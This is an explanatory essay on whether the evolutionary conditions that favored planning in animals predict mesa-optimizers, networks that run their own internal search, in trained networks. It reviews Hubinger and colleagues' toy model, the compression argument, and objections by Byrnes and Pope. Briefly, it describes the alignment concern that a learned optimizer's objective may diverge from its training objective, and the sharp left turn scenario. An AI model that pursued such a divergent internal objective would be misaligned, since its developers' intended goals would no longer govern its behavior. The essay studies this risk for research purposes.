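# Whether the evolutionary conditions for flexible planning predict mesa-optimization in trained networks

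## The claim and the two selection processes it compares

Some animals choose what to do by comparing what different actions would lead to. This kind of planning is probably uncommon. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (2013), a field study of great apes, gives reasons why most species manage without it. Inborn rules for responding to cues often time feeding and travel almost as well as possible, even for long migrations, and simple learning by association may do equally well. A brain large enough to plan also needs extra calories. Biologists have therefore looked for the conditions that make planning worthwhile, and their candidates include changing environments, long lives, demanding food sources and social rivals.

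Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have also taken an interest in how planning evolved. They have argued that training a neural network on sufficiently varied tasks will tend to produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that runs its own search while it works. If the conditions that favored planning in animals have counterparts in training, biology could help predict when mesa-optimizers appear. That depends first on how closely natural selection resembles gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks.

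### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, and offspring must inherit at least some of the differences. Darwin's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* summarizes it, adds a struggle for existence in which some variants help their bearers survive and reproduce, which changes the make-up of the population. According to the encyclopedia, biologists most often define evolution as any change in the frequency of alleles, the alternative versions of a gene, from one generation to the next.

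Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes a variant's new frequency as q′ = wq, where q is the old frequency and w is relative fitness, the variant's success in surviving and reproducing divided by the population's average. Suppose that 10 percent of a population that reproduces by cloning carry variant A and leave three surviving offspring each, while the other 90 percent leave two. The average is 2.1, so A has a relative fitness of 3/2.1, or about 1.43, and its share rises to 14.3 percent. After another generation, its share is 20 percent. No individual's genes have changed. The score in this process is the number of surviving offspring, and the frequencies change once per generation.

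Gradient descent works on a single system. A neural network contains a large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A loss function scores the output, with lower scores for better answers. The gradient records, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

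new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has one weight, equal to 1, that multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76.

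In the usual stochastic version, each step uses only a random sample of the training data. Each step takes little computation, and training takes many steps. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) trained each of their small models for 50,000 updates, using 128 training examples per update. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards, the score is usually the expected reward over an episode, which is one bounded attempt at the task.

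Selection of this kind and gradient descent have a common mathematical form. Frank writes the change in a system's parameters as Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, M rescales the step, b covers biases such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For natural selection, M is the covariance of traits across the population, so selection can change a trait only if individuals vary in it. For plain gradient descent, M is constant. As a population concentrates around its average, the statistical slopes that describe selection converge on gradients. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that small random mutations of a neural network's weights, followed by selection, amount on average to gradient descent on the loss.

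The match is looser for evolution in nature. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection but addresses the objection that the gradient biases variation toward improvement. Mutation has no such bias. Frank presents the shared equation as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and it also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method. It describes a step of change but does not determine whether a long series of steps produces a planner or a large stock of good reflexes.

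### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The terms for that difference come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm rather than its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching beforehand and the cap itself does none.

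Training can involve two optimizers. The base optimizer, such as gradient descent, selects a system by its performance. If that system is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term refers to the whole network running an optimization algorithm, not to a small agent inside it. Alignment researchers worry about mesa-optimizers mainly because their internal objectives may differ from the one used in training, but whether such systems arise is a separate question from what objectives they would have.

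Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the pair with evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and reproductive fitness is its objective. In their account, plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans have heuristics too, but their brains also search for actions that serve a goal, so people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers.

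In a footnote to this passage, Hubinger and colleagues warn that evolution is more complicated and that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny." They offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. Later discussion has sometimes dropped the warning. The mesa-optimization entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, lists humans as mesa-optimizers of natural selection without qualification. Hubinger and colleagues themselves rely more heavily on the example a few pages later, when they return to plants and animals to illustrate why diverse environments should favor search. One case of evolved search shows that a process that scores results can produce a searcher. A forecast about training also requires knowing how often this happens and under what conditions, which one case does not show.

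### Adapting, planning and searching

Much of the evidence people cite for mesa-optimization concerns a system's ability to adjust to what it has just encountered, which is weaker than mesa-optimization. Biologists call the general ability phenotypic plasticity, meaning that one genotype can produce different traits in different environments. Ku and colleagues give the example of the water flea *Daphnia*, which grows a protective helmet and tail spine when it detects chemicals released by predators. A genetically identical flea in safe water grows neither and saves the energy.

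Their counterpart in networks is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its current input while its weights stay fixed. In-weights learning slowly stores solutions in the weights through repeated updates, and Ku and colleagues compare it to genetic evolution. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) devised a separate test for each in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. To test in-context learning, they showed a model images of two kinds of written character that were not in its training data, with labels assigned afresh for each sequence, then asked it to label another image, which it could do only by using the examples in the input. To test in-weights learning, they asked it to label a familiar character that was absent from the preceding examples, so it had to rely on its weights.

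Adaptation differs from planning, and from search under an internal objective, in that it need not involve considering alternatives. A water flea adapts without considering any, and a network can too. The difference is easier to see in a forager that enters a maze each morning and finds food at the end of the left or right arm.

- A forager with a fixed habit turns left every day, because food was usually there in the past that shaped it. It does not adapt.
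- A forager with a memory for its last trip goes back to the arm where it found food, and tries the other arm after a failure. It adapts, and does well if food stays put for several days. At no point does it represent what lies ahead.
- A forager with a map meets a closed corridor, traces the remaining corridors on the map, and takes one that gets through. This is planning, since it represents possible futures and compares them. If the map is inborn and never changes, the forager plans without learning anything. Its comparison can also be quite crude, a built-in preference for open routes over blocked ones.
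- A forager with a map and a scale of values rates what it expects at the end of each route and takes the route with the highest rating. Suppose that it eats the left arm's berries somewhere else and falls ill. Their rating drops, and it turns right on its next visit without further practice. Here there are options, a search through them, and an explicit score, as the definition of an optimizer requires.

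Planning and search under an objective overlap heavily, and the boundary between them is the hardest of these to draw. Search can also cover things other than futures, such as candidate explanations of some data, so a network could be a mesa-optimizer without planning any action. Prediction can also occur without search. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) uses the example of a guided missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula, without comparing possible courses.

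Experiments with animals have to separate these abilities. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, built a maze from a six-by-six grid of towers joined by removable walkways. On each trial, a randomly chosen tower lit up and offered water. Because the start and goal kept changing, a habitual route was of little use. They also selected two layouts from about 170,000 computer-generated ones so that the shortest path often led away from the light, which penalized mice that simply headed toward it. After practice on two other layouts, eight mice chose the shortest path well above chance on their first day in each of these mazes. This is good evidence that they used knowledge of how the maze was connected. It is weaker evidence about the scale of values, since the reward at every goal was water.

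An older procedure, outcome devaluation, addresses the values. As *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes it, an animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavor of pellet. The experimenter then pairs one flavor with illness in another setting, and afterwards offers the levers again but delivers no pellets. An animal that predicts which pellet a lever brings will avoid the lever for the flavor paired with illness, while one that has only stored how rewarding each lever has been will press both equally. Moderately trained animals tend to pass the test, but after extensive training under suitable conditions, the same action can become insensitive to devaluation. So an animal may plan at one stage of training and not at another.

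Akam and colleagues also showed that a habit can easily look like planning. In the task they simulated, action A led to state *a* on 80 percent of trials and to state *b* on the rest, and action B did the reverse. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. Suppose a subject picks A, lands by chance in *b*, and receives a reward. A planner should now switch to B, which usually leads to *b*. An agent with a fixed table that selects A after a reward in *a* and B after a reward in *b* makes the same switch, although researchers had interpreted such switches as a sign of planning. In the simulations, the table produced behavior that the standard analysis would classify as planning. It also collected more reward than conventional trial-and-error learning, so selection for reward could favor it.

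The same ambiguity affects trained networks. Hubinger and colleagues single out experiments in which a network learned its own way of learning from reward as the closest that machine learning had then come to mesa-optimization. A network that keeps improving at a gambling task after its weights stop changing has adapted, but it might be following a simple rule, such as repeating whatever paid best in the last ten attempts and trying something else one time in ten. To show that the network is searching, an experimenter needs to use a test that such a rule would fail or examine the network's internal computation.

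Demski objects that the definition based on search is too narrow. Thermostats and plants steer toward outcomes through feedback, without comparing options, and a sufficiently capable system of that kind could matter as much as one that searches. This is a fair point about which systems deserve concern, but it makes the distinction between search and other kinds of steering more important for a forecast, because a condition that favors good steering may not favor search in particular.

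### The form of the inference

The argument from animals to networks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain condition favored planners among animals.
2. Training has a counterpart of that condition.
3. Training in which the counterpart is present should therefore favor planners among networks.

This is an argument by analogy. It takes some accepted similarities between two systems as grounds for expecting a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that such arguments generally give their conclusions only a degree of support. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's proposal to lay out such arguments as a table, with relations within each domain running vertically and relations between the domains running horizontally. Here the vertical relation is the causal link in biology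 between a condition and planning. The horizontal relations pair generations with weight updates, or brain tissue with computation. Many horizontal pairs give the argument little support if the vertical link is weak in biology or has no equivalent in training.

The inference can fail because its biological premise is wrong. A condition may be associated with planning in living species without having caused it to evolve, or it may have favored quick learning while something else led to planning.

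The claim can also fail because an animal's lifetime has no single counterpart in training. Whether an environment counts as changing depends on how long the animal lives, and researchers can match a lifetime to an episode, to the stretch of text a model reads at once, or to a whole training run. Each match gives a different prediction from the same biological theory. Evolution and gradient descent might also differ in what they can produce, since a gradient carries separate information about every weight, while an organism's offspring count is one number for the whole animal.

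The remaining weak point is the step from adaptation to internal search. Much of the biological theory explains when a flexible response does better than a fixed one, and experiments such as those of Ku and colleagues measure how far a network relies on its input instead of its weights. Even if the theory and experiments agreed perfectly, they would establish only a rule about adaptation, which the forager that remembers its last trip would satisfy. Predicting mesa-optimizers also requires a reason why selection would favor search over simpler ways of adapting. Hubinger and colleagues offer one in a simple model of how the work of finding good actions is divided between training and run time, but that model does not depend on animal biology.

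## Why varied tasks are expected to favor search at run time

Training can find good actions in advance and store them in a network's weights, or the trained network can search for them each time it is given a task. Hubinger and colleagues ask which performs better for a given amount of training, and they expect varied tasks to favor search. This is because stored responses have to cover every situation the network may face, while a search at run time only has to handle the current one.

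*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI systems, still uses the argument, listing varied environments among three pressures that make mesa-optimization likely. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious and called their version a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

### The model

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten bits. There are four quantities:

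- P is the base optimizer's total effort, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of distinct task instances, each of which needs its own policy, or rule for choosing actions.
- x is the amount of search that the trained system does at run time in each instance.
- f(x) is the effort the base optimizer must spend to build a system capable of that much search.

After paying f(x), the base optimizer has P − f(x) left for tuning stored responses, and it has to spread this over all N instances. The trained system can put all of its search into whichever instance it faces, so x is not divided by anything. The total optimization that each instance receives is

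(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training arrives at x*, the value of x that makes this total largest without f(x) exceeding P. One more unit of search adds 1 to the total and takes away f′(x)/N in tuning, where f′(x) is the cost of building that extra unit. If f is convex, so that each further unit is harder to build than the last, the total peaks where the gain equals the loss:

f′(x*) = N

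With 1,000 instances, it is worth spending up to 1,000 units of training effort on one more bit of search, because the same effort spent on tuning would give each instance only one bit.

### A worked example

Suppose that P = 100,000 and f(x) = 10x². Then f′(x) = 20x, and x* = N/20 until the budget runs out.

| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x*) | Stored tuning per instance | Total | Total without search |
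|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search contributes almost nothing. With 1,000, a quarter of the budget goes into building the searcher, and the total is 25 percent higher than stored tuning alone would give. With 2,000, the whole budget goes into building it. Beyond that point x* cannot rise, but the total stays at 100, while a system with only stored responses gets steadily worse as the number of instances grows.

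More training on the same tasks has the opposite effect. If P doubles to 200,000 and N stays at 1,000, x* is still 50, and all the extra effort goes into tuning. Search's share of the total falls from 40 percent to 22 percent. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' view that most networks in 2019, which took far more computation to train than to run, were collections of finely tuned heuristics.

Whether search rises gradually depends on the shape of f. If every unit of search uses the same amount of the budget, say f(x) = 1,000x, the best amount of search is zero below 1,000 instances and 100, the most the budget allows, above 1,000. The best amount also jumps if a searcher uses 10,000 units of the budget before it can do anything, plus 10x² after that. Search is then worthwhile only above about 632 instances, where x* goes from zero to about 32. Real search algorithms probably have some such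 initial requirement, since half of one may be useless, and gradient descent might then fail to reach them at all. Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f, so their model shows that more instances favor search but not how many are needed.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also notes that x, the amount of optimization a network does at run time, is limited by how much computation the network can do before it must answer. Even fifty bits of search would mean checking about 10¹⁵ options if the network tried every one, so a practical searcher needs good heuristics for ruling out options.

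### What the instances have in common

The formula divides tuning by N because it assumes that every instance needs a completely different policy and that effort on one never helps another. Few sets of tasks are like that. Suppose instead that each unit of tuning spent on one instance is worth s units to every other. The number of instances that matters for the formula is then

effective N = N/(1 + s(N − 1))

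Even slight sharing greatly reduces the effective N. If s is 0.01, 1,000 instances count as about 91, and x* drops from 50 to about 4.5. At that level of sharing, the effective N cannot exceed 100, however many instances there are. Training then gets better results by building general heuristics that work across many tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind hardly changes this.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, report an extreme case of sharing between tasks. They trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones among certain bits of a string was odd or even. The hard task covered 16 bits, and four easier tasks covered four of those bits each. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples. The successful networks probably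 computed the four small answers in one layer and combined them in the next. Variety here helped training produce a better fixed computation that did not need search.

At the other extreme, some tasks have no shared structure. After Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the argument on the AI Alignment Forum, one commenter proposed a game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after every turn. The first bit after ten turns decides the winner. Since scrambling destroys any pattern that a heuristic could use, a player has to compute ahead. The person who had argued that heuristics could reach any level of performance then limited the claim to realistic tasks, but could not define them.

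Another assumption is that f does not depend on N, so building a searcher takes the same effort however varied its tasks are. The justification is that search is a general procedure that looks the same everywhere. A commenter on the forum objected that efficient search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but hard in general. A co-author of the paper agreed that f would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they require. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither offered measurements.

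This disagreement greatly affects the result. Suppose the part of the budget needed for a searcher grows in proportion to the number of instances, as it would if each one required its own knowledge, and let f(x) = 0.01Nx². This equals the earlier 10x² at N = 1,000. N then cancels out of the condition for the optimum, so x* is 50 whether there are ten instances or a thousand. Above 4,000 instances, the budget no longer covers that much search and x* falls. So the prediction that variety favors search depends on the tasks having different solutions but much the same rules, such as mazes with different layouts or positions in a single board game.

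Search also needs an accurate idea of what each option would lead to. Commenters pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has the rules of the game built in, along with a hand-coded tree search. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that varied goals can supply this ingredient. They consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a chain of up to n subgoals, and does so at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices between pairs of goals, an observer can work out the probability p that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

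√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one on chains of up to 101 subgoals must encode a transition probability of 50 percent to within ten percentage points. Agents that pursue only immediate goals can act optimally without a model of their environment, so varied tasks do not guarantee such a model unless they are also long. The original proof covers fully observed environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observed ones. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

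A more basic difficulty with reading x as search is that any simple rule that uses fresh information would have the same advantage in the formula. There, x wins as N grows because it is the only thing that training can build once and use everywhere. The forager that returns to wherever it last found food narrows two arms down to one, which is one bit, and does so separately for every maze. Favoring search in particular would require showing that f(x) is lower for search than for such rules. Simple rules could plausibly provide the first few bits at a lower f(x), with search having the lower f(x) when a task needs many more bits, but the model does not include this.

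### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the number of tasks. Base optimizers are generally biased toward simple solutions, partly because networks have limited capacity and partly because developers often penalize large weights. A mesa-optimizer can be a compressed form of a complicated policy, since its weights need to store only a method for finding the right actions, not the actions themselves.

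One example is a network that receives a maze as input and must output a path through it. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, recording every turn takes 10,000 bits. A path-finding program of 500 characters takes about 4,000 bits, and it doesn't get longer as the maze grows. A base optimizer with a strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a network that solves any maze, even if training contained just one. The diversity formula, by contrast, gives an x* of only 0.05 for N = 1 and the earlier f(x) = 10x².

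Shared structure across tasks weakens the argument from diversity because it makes stored responses reusable, but compression is impossible without it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression. They expect the greatest gain where details vary a lot but the high-level structure is the same, as in chess.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) disputes that gradient descent has the required preference for short programs. He argues that programmers favor short programs because their own time is scarce, and that these programs often rely on search because programmers can ignore how long they run. In his account, gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, so steps used for search can't be used to compute a better direct response. He thinks the result may well be a diffuse bundle of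 heuristics, but allows for exceptions such as randomized mazes, which offer few shortcuts for a heuristic to exploit.

In a reply in *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) describes search as ignoring most constraints at first, rather than listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, first looks for a gap in the calendar and then picks a shop near the day's other errands. This way of generating heuristics works for many goals, so a system that faces varied problems and favors compact solutions should end up with a few general components of this kind. Vendrov was persuaded to expect some efficient forms of search, but still rejected the compression argument because penalties on weights favor small weights, which need not mean a short description. He added that if large language models had short descriptions, developers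 should be able to shrink them ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice they managed about twofold before performance dropped sharply.

Part of this dispute is over what "search" means. johnswentworth uses the word for any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans for them, while Vendrov reserves it for processes that evaluate many candidates. Trained systems may also combine search with stored responses. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, predicts systems in which stored responses suggest promising actions and a search refines them. *clarifying mesa optimization* likewise expects a complicated stack of heuristics that borrows elements from several search procedures.

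The closest later theory to both arguments comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a fixed set of tasks and compared two strategies. A memorizing strategy works out which of the training tasks the current input comes from. A generalizing strategy assumes that the task could be any from the wider family. With T for the number of training steps, their formula has the form

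log odds of memorizing = γT^(1−α) × (memorizing's advantage in loss) − (memorizing's extra complexity)

where γ and α are constants fitted to the data. More tasks make memorizing more complex, which favors the general strategy, and more training steps favor memorizing. Both effects run in the same direction as in the toy model. After fitting only three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs very closely. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar division mathematically: with 10 training tasks, the error on test data grows as training continues, while with 100 it falls steadily.

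The results from Wurgaft and colleagues support the idea that simplicity and variety together favor working things out at run time. They are weaker evidence for search, because the general strategy may not require it. In one experiment, networks estimated the mix of colors in an urn from the balls drawn, and the general strategy amounts to counting the balls of each color seen so far and adding a small constant to each count. Wider networks also memorized more, which suggests that the preference for simple solutions weakens as networks grow.

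### Restricting tasks

If variety encourages mesa-optimizers, developers might avoid them by keeping each system's training narrow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services that together do what a single general system would, and hope this approach could remain competitive.

Their model implies that dividing tasks among separate services requires more training. If the 1,000 instances of the worked example are split among 100 services, each service gets ten instances and 1,000 units of training. Each then does only half a bit of search, but the total per instance is 100.25, compared with 125 for the single system. Matching the single system would take about 25 percent more training overall. If the tasks share structure, the difference could be larger, because the services could not reuse one another's tuning. The networks that never learned the 16-bit task on its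 own are an extreme example, although Michaud and colleagues call that task contrived and observe that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text.

Narrow training also doesn't remove the pressure to compress, since the maze argument applies even to a system trained on a single task. Restricting tasks would work best at preventing search when simple rules can handle the whole task, as in tic-tac-toe. Some narrow tasks, perhaps including predicting what people will do, may still call for search.

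### Plants and animals as an illustration

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the diversity argument with their earlier contrast between plants and humans. Natural selection has to spread its optimization across the many circumstances organisms meet, so the policies it builds directly into plants must be simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in more complex ways because they do some of the optimizing themselves.

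A test of the model would compare cases with different values of N and check whether search increases with N. Comparing plants with animals doesn't do this, because both live in the same varied world. An oak and the squirrel in it face many of the same winters and droughts. They probably differ more in f(x), since an organism without neurons is much further from being able to search, and in how much they could use the results of a search, since an oak cannot move around. The example also leaves out the many animals that have nervous systems and live in diverse environments but seem to manage with habits and inborn rules.

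Even with better-matched species, a biologist would have to decide what counts as an instance. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one environment may keep its broad features while its details change at random, and another may alternate between two quite different types. For a squirrel, an instance could be one nut to bury, one winter, or a whole life.

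## Whether a lifetime corresponds to an episode, a context window or a training run

Biological theories of learning distinguish between what changes during one life and what changes only from one generation to the next. Applying them to a network requires deciding whether an episode, a context window or a training run counts as a life. A context window is the text or data that a model can use at once while its weights stay fixed. A training run is the whole process that turns the initial weights into the finished model.

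| Counterpart of a life | Inherited | Learned | Lost at the end | Outer process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an animal's actual life) | Genome | Skills and knowledge in the brain | Nearly everything, except what others have copied | Natural selection |
| Episode | Weights at the start of the attempt | What has happened so far, if the network has a memory | That memory | Gradient descent on reward |
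| Context window | Weights of the model | Facts and patterns in the current input | All of them, once the input is gone | Gradient descent, mostly on errors in predicting text |
| Training run | Code, including the learning rule and the network's layout | Everything in the weights | Nothing while the model stays in use; the weights, if developers start again from scratch | Developers' revisions of the code |

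Ku and colleagues in effect treat the context window as a lifetime when they compare in-context learning to plasticity. Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that what a model learns in context is gone after every instance. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, likewise treats the start of a session with a finished model as the model's birth, while conceding that this newborn is far more capable than a human baby. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (2026) also describes language model training as a very fast kind of evolution.

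Suppose biologists show that a certain kind of changing environment favors animals that learn. If a lifetime corresponds to a context window, gradient descent takes the place of natural selection, and the theory predicts that training on data that change in the same way will produce a network that learns from its input. The prediction is similar if a lifetime corresponds to an episode, as long as the network can remember what it has already tried. In both cases the learner is inside the network, where a mesa-optimizer would have to be.

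If a lifetime corresponds to a training run, developers take the place of natural selection, and under the same theory a changing world should lead them to write programs that learn. They did so long ago, and the learner is gradient descent. The trained network then corresponds to what an adult has learned during its life. This could include a search method, just as a person can learn to analyze chess positions, but theories about why brains evolved would not explain it. Developers might also write a planner by hand, as they did with AlphaZero's tree search, but it would not be a mesa-optimizer because training did not produce it. So the comparison with evolution predicts a learned optimizer inside the network only if a lifetime corresponds to an episode or a context window.

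### The genome as training code

The best-known argument that a lifetime corresponds to a training run comes from Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Byrnes compares the human genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man. Learning during a person's life corresponds to training the program, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained program. The genome is far too small to hold what an adult knows, much as training code contains none of the finished network's weights. Evolution has no counterpart in the 2021 comparison, because engineers write the code. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes gave evolution a minor counterpart, an automated search over a handful of settings.

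His target is a particular forecast, in which an outer algorithm such as gradient descent does most of the work of designing an inner algorithm, and the inner algorithm can then build up an understanding of the world on its own. He distinguishes five cases:

1. The inner algorithm needs the outer one in order to keep learning. Byrnes puts human learning here, because the brain edits its own connections constantly, even during a conversation. He considers this a very plausible design for AGI, and it fits his comparison with training code.
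2. The inner algorithm learns everything from scratch, after which the outer one edits it and starts it again. Evolution produced the human brain this way. For an AGI, Byrnes expects each run to take at least weeks or months, which would give the outer algorithm only dozens of bits of information to work with. Engineers would not wait for it and would do most of the design themselves.
3. Developers usually carry the knowledge over from one version of the inner algorithm to the next. To do this they must already have designed the format in which the system stores its knowledge, which leaves much less for the outer algorithm to design.
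4. Developers write the starting knowledge themselves, so they again have to design its format.
5. The outer algorithm supplies both the starting knowledge and a way to keep expanding it.

In case 5, gradient descent would produce a learner, as evolution did, but would also fill it with knowledge that no human has at birth. Byrnes gives two reasons to doubt that this will happen, one of which concerns incentives. A network trained to read a biology textbook and then answer a quiz can succeed either by learning from the book during the task or by already knowing the biology. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. Developers can easily reward knowledge alone by withholding the book, but rewarding learning alone is harder because prior knowledge helps with almost any learning task. This problem did not arise in evolution because a genome is too small to hold the textbook's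 contents.

Byrnes's other reason is that developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent must be able to build an understanding of the world in the weights, and the network must be able to build one in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while running. He expects developers to notice that gradient descent works and to keep running it while people use the system, which would be case 1.

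Byrnes also argues more generally that people should leave programs to automated search when they are complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are slow to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people can write them directly. He thinks a learned version would also be slower, because a network has to build every operation, even sorting a list, from the arithmetic its layers perform. One commenter estimated the slowdown at well under tenfold for most useful algorithms. Tree search is also simple to write and slow to run, so Byrnes's reasoning suggests that developers would write planners themselves.

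Byrnes says his treatment of case 5 is probably the weakest part of the argument. He writes that if that case came about, "the evolution analogy would plausibly be OK after all."

### Whether current models fit case 5

Byrnes was writing when OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was the best-known language model. He granted that it had at least part of case 5, since gradient descent had given it much knowledge and it could work some things out. But he thought it could not keep expanding its knowledge without further training, if only because its context window was finite. Commenters replied that GPT-3 could already read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it. They also thought its ability to learn a task from a few examples was the kind of opaque, learned algorithm that he considered unlikely.

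Context windows have since grown a great deal. In a 2026 interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models with a context of a million tokens, or word fragments, learn and adapt very well within it. Amodei doesn't think any of the usual correspondences is exact. He places a language model's initial training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because the network starts from random weights while a baby's brain starts with considerable structure. In his view, in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning.

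The incentive problem is less severe than the textbook example suggests, because a model cannot learn everything it needs in advance. It could not have learned the freshly assigned labels in the test by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, for example. The same is true of ordinary text on a smaller scale. A model can know English grammar before it processes a new novel, but it has to learn who the characters are from the novel itself. Training on such text therefore rewards both prior knowledge and learning from context. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, and the model continued the pattern, though not very well.

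Researchers still disagree about how much this learning amounts to. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, but notes that the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and any examples in the input. In his 2025 review, Byrnes set a higher standard, wanting systems that can judge which ideas make sense, discard the bad ones and keep building on the rest, as scientists do when they revise a textbook. He thought publicly available models at the time could do this only within a context window, which he considered far more limited than changing the weights.

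Current models therefore fit case 5 fairly well in their starting knowledge and partly in their learning. The missing part, adding lasting knowledge, matters more for AGI than for mesa-optimization. A network that searches for a path through a maze is a mesa-optimizer even if it then forgets the maze. Even if Byrnes is right that training will not produce an open-ended learner, it could still produce a modest searcher like this.

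### A billion updates before each outer step

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the comparison on different grounds. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. Nate Soares, who proposed the scenario, cites human history in support, since people went from stone tools to Moon landings with little genetic change. Pope thinks this sudden progress has a specific explanation that does not apply to training.

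His argument starts from how much learning takes place between two steps of evolution. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds per year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

before natural selection takes a single step. Then the person dies, and in most species everything the brain has learned is lost. Human culture saves some of it. If only one part in 10,000 survives, each generation still passes on the equivalent of about 126,000 updates, so by Pope's estimate culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This treats one brain update as equal to one evolutionary step, and Pope suspects that the brain's updates are actually better.

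Pope argues that developers could reproduce these conditions only by deliberately creating an inner optimizer, giving it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer one, and letting it run without supervision. They have good reason not to. Most of the computation in AI development goes into one large training run, and relatively little into trying out alternative learning procedures. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation.

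Pope thus agrees with Byrnes about what a lifetime corresponds to. He compares the brain's learning to the whole training process, including gradient descent. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later overview of the debate, describes training in Pope's account as more like one continuous lifetime.

Pope's numbers change if a life corresponds to a context window. If each token counts as one inner step, a window of a million tokens allows a million steps, or about one for every 1,260 in Pope's human life. The inner process is therefore much shorter relative to the outer one. What the network has learned from its input still disappears at the end, which is the feature Pope considers so wasteful in evolution. Tokens and brain updates are not really comparable units, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

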